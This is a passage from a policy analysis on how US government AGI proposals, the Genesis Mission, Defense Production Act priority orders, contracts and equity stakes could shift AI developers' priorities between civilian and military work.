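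His argument is one for precaution, and it would apply even if China had no AGI program. That may be reasonable when being second could be a disaster. But officials in Beijing could reason the same way about the United States, and an American crash program with the highest defense priority would give them much better evidence of a race than the commission had published about China. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four of them and the United States had dozens.

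China's progress since then has made the competition more obvious, but its government's aims remain unclear. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that American companies can download and run themselves. The report found that the models performed close to the best available and that their low cost was helping them spread through the American economy, which it described as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a faster American project would also give Chinese developers better models to copy, unless it was much better protected than today's labs.

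### What Congress did with it

Congress has not created the program. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, welcomed the commission's report. In a post quoted in NTD's *Bipartisan Panel Urges Congress to Revoke China's Trade Privileges*, he said Congress would keep using the commission's conclusions and recommendations "to combat China". The report also covered tariffs, investment and Taiwan, and he was responding to all of it, so his post only weakly endorses the AGI project. The trade-law article *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* noted that Congress and the executive branch often do not act on the commission's advice. By early 2025, according to Axios, lawmakers were mostly occupied with the budget.

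The commission moved on to other subjects. Its main technology proposal in 2025 was the quantum initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). It also proposed that Chinese customers be able to use the most powerful permitted AI chips only by renting them through the cloud, where American companies could watch for military use. It put another recommendation about advanced technology in a classified annex. Kuiken referred Jordan Schneider, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk, to the annex when Schneider jokingly asked whether that recommendation was another Manhattan Project.

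In the same conversation, published as ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken said the commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. Schneider replied that government action had turned out to be unnecessary because private investors had supplied a few trillion dollars. This is probably the best explanation for why the idea faded in Congress. The commissioners had wanted public money to speed up AGI, and investors were already supplying more than Congress was likely to.

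Schriver and Kuiken, who had explained the AGI project to Axios, were chair and vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission when its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18. The commission's published advice on AI was mostly about restrictions. Radio Free Asia (2026), in *美国会对华年度报告出炉*, described proposals for independent security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. Companies that sell advanced chips to China would also have to show that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed. The summary mentions no AGI program, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations.

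The second of those proposals would still reserve scarce chip production, but for American needs in general, including those of hospitals, banks and AI companies with no military customers. The DX rating of 2024 would have reserved it for one project.

### A project to keep secrets

The risk of espionage is another argument for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up and protect a national project, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to justify a government project. He expected that researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and that the government would have to guard the data centers.

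Better security would benefit civilians, because a thief who copies a model can use it for anything and has no reason to keep its safety restrictions. The government could guard a laboratory without choosing its research, just as the police can protect a hospital without running it.

The people who know how to stop foreign spies mostly work for intelligence agencies. If those agencies decided who could work at the lab, what it could publish and where it could keep its models, they would have a good deal of influence even before they bought anything. A lab can lose much of its civilian role this way, as General Electric's atomic power laboratory at Schenectady did when it moved into submarine work, which brought secrecy with it. A secured AGI project would already be secret before any military work began, so the risk to its civilian mission seems smaller, though it would grow if only people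 with clearances could see what the lab was doing.

### Nationalization without a military aim

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (October 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control, and argued that people's jobs and freedom were at stake as well as their lives. His case for nationalization had little to do with beating China. He did not trust the companies to set their own limits, and cited, among other examples, a draft bill supported by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He read the threshold as permission to kill up to 50.

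Some readers thought Ackerman wanted to rescue the companies from a financial crash. Three days later, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called nationalization "a sovereignty question" and suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

His choice of law is awkward for a civilian project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act may let the president compel companies to accept contracts and control the supply of essential materials, which could stop anyone outside a government project from training a leading model. This might have much the same effect as nationalization. But the president would have to justify each step as necessary for national defense, so a takeover meant to protect workers from AI companies would legally depend on the needs of the armed forces.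 His plan to pay nothing would also probably fail in court, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes.

Ackerman worried that the AI industry was embedding itself in the security state. Seizing the companies would remove their owners, but it would also give the labs to the same government that runs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If Congress wanted to keep the labs at a distance from both, it would have to pass a separate law setting out their charter. That would probably be harder than the seizure, which a president could begin alone.

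Others want the public to share in the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Trump administration officials have also held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that only collected dividends would have little reason to redirect a company. But with half the votes it could probably choose the managers, and a later administration could use those votes for purposes other than sharing profits.

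### Thierer's objection

Thierer rejects state ownership of AI companies, whether the government takes over a company or only buys shares. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will be useful, and that competing companies find out by trying things. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

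His argument is strongest against a single national project, because merging all the leading labs would end the competition between them. It is weaker against a passive shareholding, which need not change how a company is run. It also does not address Aschenbrenner's stated reason for wanting a merger, which was that competing labs may be unable to slow down when that would be safer.

Competition would also give the military other suppliers. This matters more for redirection than Thierer's point about innovation, and it seems to have helped protect NASA. A civilian lab could then turn down some military work without leaving the country undefended, whereas every refusal by a merged project would look like a threat to national security.

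Thierer's alternative would therefore protect civilian work indirectly, by leaving the military many companies to buy from. It would not stop a private company from choosing to work mainly for the Pentagon if the Pentagon paid well.

### Controls that stop short of a takeover

The government could also supervise the labs without running them. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for independent reviewers inside the companies right away, while a bipartisan commission of officials and outsiders works out what the government's role should be. She compares the commission to those Congress set up after the Cold War and the September 11, 2001 attacks.

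Under this plan, the companies would still pay for their own research and decide what to build. Only reviewers from the defense or intelligence agencies would bring military requirements. Baird's commission is harder to predict because its members could recommend almost anything, including a national project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also a bipartisan panel of experts, recommended a race to AGI.

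The September 2026 accord was milder still, since it was voluntary. Binding rules had less success. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while Florida was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety measures. These efforts could slow a developer or delay a release, but none would give military orders priority over civilian ones.

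### Does the Manhattan Project comparison fit?

The Manhattan Project had one product, the atomic bomb, so its managers could judge every task by whether it helped build one, and they knew when they had succeeded. AGI would be useful for medicine, teaching, engineering and war, so a project that built it would then have to choose which uses to pursue. A government that copied the Manhattan Project's structure would leave that choice to a chain of command designed to make weapons.

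*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the government could get what it needs from AGI by buying it from private suppliers. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments mostly buy these from private suppliers and are often not the largest customer. They do not need to nationalize an industry to use its products in war or to keep their military secrets.

Some of its examples are weaker than they look, because they fit Aschenbrenner's prediction of government first and markets afterwards about as well as they fit his critics' view. The US military paid for much of the early work on electronic computers, and the internet grew out of a Defense Department network. Private companies took over later.

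Electricity is the better example, but it differs from AGI in ways that matter to Aschenbrenner. No country could copy another's power stations the way it could copy software, and a lead of a few months in building them never threatened to decide a war. If AGI could be copied that easily and a short lead could decide a war, a government would have good reason to want more than a customer's influence. If AGI's effects spread gradually, as electricity's did, the government could buy it from competing companies and would have much less reason to take over a developer.

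The Manhattan Project comparison does not show that military work must come first. Even an urgent national project could use part of its compute for medicine or safety research, because the same general model could serve military and civilian users. A trained model can be copied, whereas uranium used in a bomb was no longer available for a reactor. Military and civilian users would still compete for chips and researchers, but the trade-off is less severe than the one the Atomic Energy Commission faced in 1947.

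### Which proposals make military advantage the purpose?

| Proposal | Form of control | Main reason | Place of military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Merged labs under government command | Survive a dangerous period and stay ahead of China | The purpose at first; civilian uses later |
| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | Long contracts and top defense priority | Reach AGI before China | The purpose in effect, though not in so many words |
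| *America's Superintelligence Project* | A secured national project | Keep AI secrets from foreign spies | Close to the purpose |
| Ackerman | Seizure without payment | Take a dangerous technology from its owners | Possible |
| Sanders | Half of the shares | Public ownership | Possible |
| Baird | Reviewers inside the labs, and a commission | Reduce the risk of catastrophe | Little affected |

The U.S.-China commission's recommendation is the hardest to classify as military or civilian. It calls for American "leadership" in AGI, which could include an economic lead, and never mentions weapons. But it would have the secretary of defense prioritize the project, and Kuiken defended it by citing strategic disadvantage. A manager looking to it for guidance would learn that the project should beat a rival, but not which civilian needs, such as medicine, education or industry, it should serve.

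A developer built on that recommendation, or on Aschenbrenner's forecast, would have no civilian mission to be redirected from. Redirection is a danger mainly for proposals that would bring AGI under public control for other reasons. In France, a plutonium plan that the government had presented as civilian made it easier to decide later to build the bomb. Similarly, a state that had taken over an AGI developer to protect jobs or share the profits would already control the model, chips and staff when its military asked for them.

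## How do existing US government AI programmes divide civilian and military work?

No US agency is building AGI itself. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is the closest to a public AI developer. The department runs the laboratories that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission before Congress broke it up. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, work mainly on nuclear weapons for the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's warheads. Two smaller bodies also work on AI, a Commerce Department center that tests models and a Pentagon committee that plans for AGI.

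### What the order asks for

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The secretary of energy runs the program, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Its main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, robotic laboratories and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and automate research. The program aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

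The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the program to work on, in fields that had to include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microelectronics. None of these fields is military, though the armed forces have an interest in all of them. But the order lists stronger national security among the program's benefits and refers to the platform's "national security and competitiveness mission". The Department of Energy's official web page for the program, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), gives its three aims as energy dominance, discovery science and national security. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the order does not rank defense above other aims.

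An executive order is much weaker than a statutory charter. The president can replace it with another order, and under its final section, no one has the right to enforce it in court. The secretary must report every year on matters such as publications, student users and commercial partnerships, but the report goes to the president and need not include how much computing time went to weapons. The order also has no rule for who gets priority when the supercomputers are full.

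### Who pays for it

The order came without a budget. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The White House then asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. Both chambers refused the request (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the program and told Wilkinson it was "limited by funding".

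Other agencies have promised more. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted commitments from more than 15 of them. AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. If the $5 billion includes both sums, the Pentagon accounts for about 30 percent of it. The 2027 commitment alone would be nearly three times what the Senate draft allows the Energy Department.

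It is less clear what the Pentagon's money would buy. The Pentagon's main project is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system it is developing with Livermore. Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, put the cost at $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027, which is only about a ninth of that year's commitment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, explained the spending to FedScoop by pointing to quantum computing and biomanufacturing. In the White House announcement, he said the purpose was to support "the American warfighter". Some of the money may also go to research the Pentagon would have funded anyway.

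AI companies take part mainly as suppliers. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wilkinson reports that by November 2026 industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Google's share included $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units used to meter model use. The $2.5 billion is more than five times the Senate's figure, but companies set the value of such donations themselves.

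The Genesis Mission trains scientific models but gets many of its most advanced general models from companies, which limits what we can learn from it about a public AGI developer. Military requirements could change what its scientists work on without changing what the next leading model is built to do.

### What the awards were for

The Department of Energy chose 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026 and announced another 18 in October. It counts 297 for the year, one more than the two announcements add up to. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) sorts the July projects by lead institution: universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The type of lead institution is weak evidence of a project's purpose, since a weapons laboratory can study fusion power and a university can work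 for the Pentagon.

The topics and sponsors of the call for proposals are a better guide. The Department of Energy's call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), was issued by six civilian offices, which cover science, nuclear energy, electricity, critical minerals, oil and geothermal energy, and environmental cleanup. The NNSA was not among them, though its laboratories could apply. Applicants had to choose from nine topics, such as biotechnology, fusion and discovery science, none of which was weapons or defense. Judged by topic and sponsor, all the awards count as civilian.

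The projects mostly support this. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, the largest July award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve both the development time and the operating costs of nuclear reactors. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Those 13, about 5 percent of the July total, would count as military only if projects were classified by laboratory rather than by subject.

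In October the Department of Energy awarded a total of $159 million to 12 larger projects. The table classifies nine of them based on their descriptions in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Project | Lead | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a fusion machine | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Civilian energy |
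| Mapping geothermal reservoirs | University of California, Irvine | Civilian energy |
| Extracting rare-earth elements | University of Illinois | Civilian industry |
| Predicting RNA structures | University of California, San Diego | Crops and useful microbes |
| Designing enzymes | University of Washington | Basic and industrial biology |
| Calculations in particle physics | MIT | Basic science |
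| Running particle accelerators | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Basic science |
| Correcting errors in quantum computers | Harvard University | Doubtful |
| Chips for space, radiation and extreme cold | Fermilab | Doubtful |

The chip project is the harder of the two doubtful cases. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, needs detector electronics that survive radiation and cold, but military satellites and nuclear weapons also need radiation-proof chips. The other project, on error correction, would make quantum computers useful to chemists and to an intelligence agency that wanted to break codes. Both projects count as civilian if the test is who requested and paid for the work, because the department's Office of Science funds them.

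The method has a serious weakness, however. Only civilian offices issued the call, so the awards could not have included weapons work funded by the NNSA and were bound to be almost all civilian.

### Where the weapons work is

The military side is easier to see in the program's lists of the national challenges it aims to address. The Department of Energy published the first list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, in February 2026. By July, more than 15 agencies had helped expand it into a longer list, the department's *Genesis Mission*.

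| Main subject | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear threats | 6 | 6 |
| Mixed or doubtful | 2 | 3 |
| Civilian | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 26 | 33 |

The February cases that were hard to classify as civilian or military were a plan to digitize eight decades of nuclear records, including those of classified weapon tests, and another to run more experiments at nuclear research facilities. The July cases were the detection of biological threats, the analysis of software for hidden flaws, and "American Space Superiority". NASA contributes most of the problems in the space challenge, which include a base on the Moon, although the challenge's name sounds military. The Pentagon also takes part in some challenges counted as civilian, namely those on drug discovery, industrial biology, living systems and quantum technology.

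The share of challenges plainly about nuclear security fell from 23 percent to 18 percent, but the military work became broader. In July the Pentagon and the NNSA added a joint challenge to design parts for conventional as well as nuclear weapons, and to cut the time this takes from years to months. Both lists include AI agents that would invent and test ways to purify plutonium. Counting challenges also doesn't measure their cost, and one weapons program could easily cost more than several in basic science.

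Civilian and weapons staff manage this work together. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes joint teams across the department's offices and the NNSA, with common standards and milestones. This could give civilian scientists useful tools from the weapons laboratories, which have excellent computing. It could also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether civilian or weapons needs had shaped a tool.

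### Did the program take money from other research?

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, accused the Energy Department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright answered that the program took nothing from the Office of Science, because the AI tools apply across all scientific fields, AIP reported. In a November 2026 interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

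Foster's charge is plausible. The order brought no new money, and the $294 million in the call for proposals came from "prior and current fiscal year funds". The president had also asked for a 15 percent cut to the Office of Science, while a House committee proposed a 1 percent increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). Wright's reply only partly answers the objection. A chemist who wins a Genesis award is still doing chemistry, but one whose experiments have no use for AI may lose a grant and gain nothing from the new tools. Showing how much money moved would require accounts from each of the department's offices.

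Even if Foster is right, the money he was worried about would have moved from some civilian research to other civilian research that uses AI, not to national-security work.

### The bodies that test and plan

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the standards agency. The institute tested leading models, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new ones before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation.

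The center kept the voluntary testing but focused on dangers clearly linked to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also began looking for security flaws and foreign influence in other countries' models, and became responsible for opposing foreign rules that might burden American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

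Part of this shift predated the new name. In November 2024 the institute had already formed a group with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI for national-security risks. The center narrowed the range of harms it prioritized, but it did not simply exchange safety for defense, since checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is also safety work. The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. AIP reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months.

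In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI. The act requires the department to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop into AGI, what rival countries are doing, and how the armed forces should adopt such systems while people keep the power to override them. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027. The Pentagon issued a strategy for rapid adoption of AI in January 2026, before the committee was due to be formed.

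The committee does not build anything and has no civilian mission that military work could displace. But it is a natural place for the armed forces to work out what they would want from AGI, and they could later present those wishes to a public developer as military requirements. Congress did not order any civilian science agency to do similar planning for AGI.

### Redirection, or a mixed mission from the start?

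The Genesis Mission has had both civilian and national security aims from the start. Its founding order included national security, and its first list of challenges, less than three months later, included nuclear weapons. Since then, the number of challenges plainly about nuclear weapons has stayed the same, while the number of civilian challenges has grown from 18 to 24. The research agenda is probably the most informative sign of redirection toward military work, and so far it gives little evidence of it.

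The budget is more worrying because the Pentagon could become the program's largest federal funder in 2027, if Congress settles near the Senate's $468 million and the Pentagon delivers its $1.3 billion. Civilian researchers might welcome the money, especially for biology and quantum computing, but the program's managers would then find it harder to refuse the Pentagon. The next thing to check would be how the platform's computing time is divided between weapons staff and everyone else, which the department would have to publish.

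The program also has some of the protection that NASA had, because the Pentagon can buy AI from companies and the NNSA has its own laboratories, supercomputers and appropriations.

The order requires the secretary to revise the challenges every year. The February 2026 list gives outsiders a baseline they never had for the Atomic Energy Commission, and they could compare each new list with it as long as the department keeps publishing the weapons challenges along with the rest.

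## Through what channels can a national-security customer change a developer's priorities?

If the Pentagon becomes the Genesis Mission's largest federal funder in 2027, it will gain influence there even without issuing commands. The government can also change an AI developer's priorities more directly by legally requiring it to fill government orders first, owning shares in it, controlling chips and building sites, and deciding who may see classified work. At a chartered developer, it can also influence appointments and budgets.

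### Revenue and long contracts

A contract changes a developer's priorities mainly through the leases and hiring that follow it, because the developer still owes rent and salaries if the payments stop. The customer then has little need to make threats, because managers who need a renewal will find out what the customer wants before deciding what the next model should do.

The Pentagon already uses long contracts to change what weapons makers build. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts meant to sharply increase the output of nine kinds of missiles and rockets. A company may build a second production line to fill several years of orders, which it would rarely do for a single year's.

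AI labs are harder to influence in this way because they have many other customers and investors. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million. A year later, 5 percent of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Losing a $200 million contract would not stop a training run, but losing a customer that supplied a third of the revenue might.

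A national-security customer can also change a developer's priorities through contract terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A company can refuse such terms and give up the business, but refusing becomes harder once its rivals have accepted them.

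Congress limits what the Pentagon can promise. Since October 2026 a stopgap law has funded the government, and it lasts until December 11. Until then the Pentagon cannot start producing new items, raise production rates or begin multiyear purchases that depend on buying parts in bulk ahead of time, as Smith (2026) explains in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. Lawmakers made an exception of up to $2.85 billion for national security systems. Federal agencies can also usually cancel a contract for work they no longer want. A developer that has expanded to serve the Pentagon bears most of this risk, which gives it another reason to keep the Pentagon satisfied.

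### Orders that go first

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Under its first title, the government can allocate materials, services and facilities, make a company accept a contract, and move government orders ahead of the company's other orders.

A priority-rated order is one that a US company must by law fill before its other orders. The Commerce Department's regulation provides for two ratings:

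- A **DO** order goes ahead of every unrated order.
- A **DX** order goes ahead of unrated orders and DO orders. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a program for this rating.

When two orders have the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. A supplier must displace other work only if it cannot otherwise deliver on time, but it must then displace even work already under way. It must also put the same rating on its purchases for the job, so the rating on an order to an AI lab could pass down to the lab's cloud provider and chip supplier. The Act protects the supplier from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

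The government regularly uses priority ratings to buy software and computing services. Rozenshtein therefore considers priority access to an existing AI model well established. Priority ratings would probably also cover an order for computing time that a developer already sells.

The Act applies less clearly to training. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A developer that sells customized versions of its models could hardly refuse to customize one for the Army, but it would have a much better case for refusing to train a new general model to the Army's specifications if it had never done that for a customer.

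### Forcing a company to accept a contract

The government could use its broader power to compel contracts and allocate resources. During the Korean War it rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it redirected vaccines and test kits. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

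Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily produce. Baker thinks Congress would have written this power into the law if it had intended to grant it. The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of officials who claim sweeping powers based on vague wording.

The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship to civilians. The statute requires these findings only for such controls, so an ordinary rated order does not need them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), however, describes them as a condition for any use of Title I.

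The government came close to testing these limits in February 2026. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein separates two demands that the government might have made:

- **Claude without the contract's restrictions.** The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government, though neither side had a certain case.
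- **A retrained Claude without its built-in safeguards.** This looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A court would also have to consider whether forced retraining violated the company's freedom of speech, which no court has settled.

No judge ruled on either demand. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and was moving to designate the company a supply-chain risk instead.

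The Act could therefore give the military priority in using an existing model fairly easily, but it would be a poor tool for making a private lab develop its next model for military purposes.

The government may not need to win in court, though. Breaking a formal order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want just because they might have the power to compel it. Managers who expect a long legal fight may prefer to negotiate, and outsiders may never learn what the company gave up.

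### An Act that may lapse

The Defense Production Act's main powers are temporary. In September 2026 Congress postponed their expiry from September 30 to December 11 through a stopgap law reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some provisions never expire. The protection against damages claims is one of them.

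A developer would still have to fill existing orders during a short lapse in the Defense Production Act. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones. But they can arguably keep placing rated orders under existing framework contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A national-security customer with a broad rated contract for AI services could therefore arguably keep most of its power to place priority orders.

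A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to 2031 and let the president use the first title only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in August it still had no Senate counterpart.

The new limit might not restrain a president much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force. But the president would have to connect an order for AI services to one of them, and a court could ask whether the connection was real. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have kept widening the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. A broad definition could also help a civilian AI project, since the government could give a priority rating to an order for medical research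 during an epidemic.

The Act no longer lets the government seize property outright, because Congress let that power expire in 1953. This is another problem for Ackerman's idea of using the Act to nationalize the AI companies.

The Defense Production Act also lets officials and companies negotiate voluntary agreements that help national defense. Talks can begin once the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, as President Trump did in June 2026 over shortages in munitions production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026). Companies that take part get some protection from antitrust law. Rival AI labs could in principle use the same procedure to pool chips or researchers for a defense project, without merging or needing a new statute.

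### What one rated order could do

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Civilian users take 50, the training of new models takes 30, safety work takes 12, and 8 are spare. A rated order then takes 20. The spare units cover 8 of those, so managers must find the other 12 among the 92 units in use. If they cut everything in proportion, each use keeps

$$1 - \frac{12}{92} \approx 0.87$$

of what it had. The table compares this with two other ways of sharing the loss.

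| Rule | Civilian users | Training | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Cut all three in proportion | 43.5 | 26.1 | 10.4 |
| Protect users, cut the rest in proportion | 50 | 21.4 | 8.6 |
| Protect users and training | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The military gets the same 20 units in every case, but safety work loses anywhere from about an eighth of its compute to all of it. How much harm the order does depends on the rule for sharing the loss, and the regulation on rated orders does not set that rule. The regulation puts rated orders ahead of unrated ones, and safety research is usually not an order.

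A private lab's managers would be tempted to choose the last row. Users can leave for a rival even if they cannot sue, and more of them may leave if the lab trains its next model late, whereas a weaker safety program may do no visible damage for years. A guaranteed minimum for safety work would remove the temptation. Even if safety work were fully protected from the cut, users would still get 42.5 units and training 25.5, not much less than under the proportional cut.

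Spare capacity reduces the cut to civilian uses only for the first order. If a second order took another 20 units after a proportional cut, all 20 would have to come from civilian uses, and safety work would fall from 10.4 units to 7.8. A developer could make up for a month's interruption by running the delayed jobs later, but a two-year order would redirect a fifth of its compute for that whole period.

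The difference between a DO and a DX rating would matter if some of the civilian users had rated orders. A disaster agency's DO order could take precedence over another DO order with a later delivery date, but not over a DX order. The U.S.-China commission's 2024 proposal would therefore have let an AGI project displace other government work as well as commercial customers.

### What shares give the government

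In August 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel by buying 433 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of the money came from grants that Intel was already expecting under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip production, so the administration did not have to ask Congress for new funding.

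Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner, with no board seat or special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But it received an option to buy another 5 percent of the company cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. That option makes it more expensive for Intel to abandon manufacturing, which the administration wants to keep in the country, and may affect Intel's strategy more than the government's votes do.

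A government can also have considerable power with hardly any shares. To win approval for its merger with the Japanese company Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave the U.S. government a single "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials stop it from selling a data center or ending a military product line. The veto would be less useful for starting new work, since officials could not use it to make the developer build a new model.

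On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters about a plan to give the public "pieces" of the big AI companies. OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. A month later, Altman was suggesting a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. The plan might need an act of Congress.

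A five percent stake would give the government little say over who runs OpenAI, because since the company's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed its directors. But even a fund that only collected dividends would profit from military sales, as any investor would.

OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government may reveal more about the government's influence than the votes that would come with it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby mentioned theories that Altman wanted to befriend Trump or secure government contracts. Altman's own explanation is that Americans should share in the gains from AI. If the theories are right, the government already had considerable influence over OpenAI before owning any of it, and a company willing to give away billions for the government's goodwill would probably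 be reluctant to refuse a military customer.

The offer had apparently not led to a deal by November, but the government kept buying stakes in other industries. In July the council's podcast counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, and in November Klaassen put the number of companies at 40. It also matters which department holds the shares. The Commerce Department could have many reasons to want a stake in an AI lab, while the Defense Department would probably want one because it needed something from the lab. By the podcast's count, the Commerce Department had made 17 of the deals and the Defense Department seven.

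In June 2026 a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, an oversight board, and regular briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House bill on the Defense Production Act would set limits on shares bought under that law.

### Chips, power and sites

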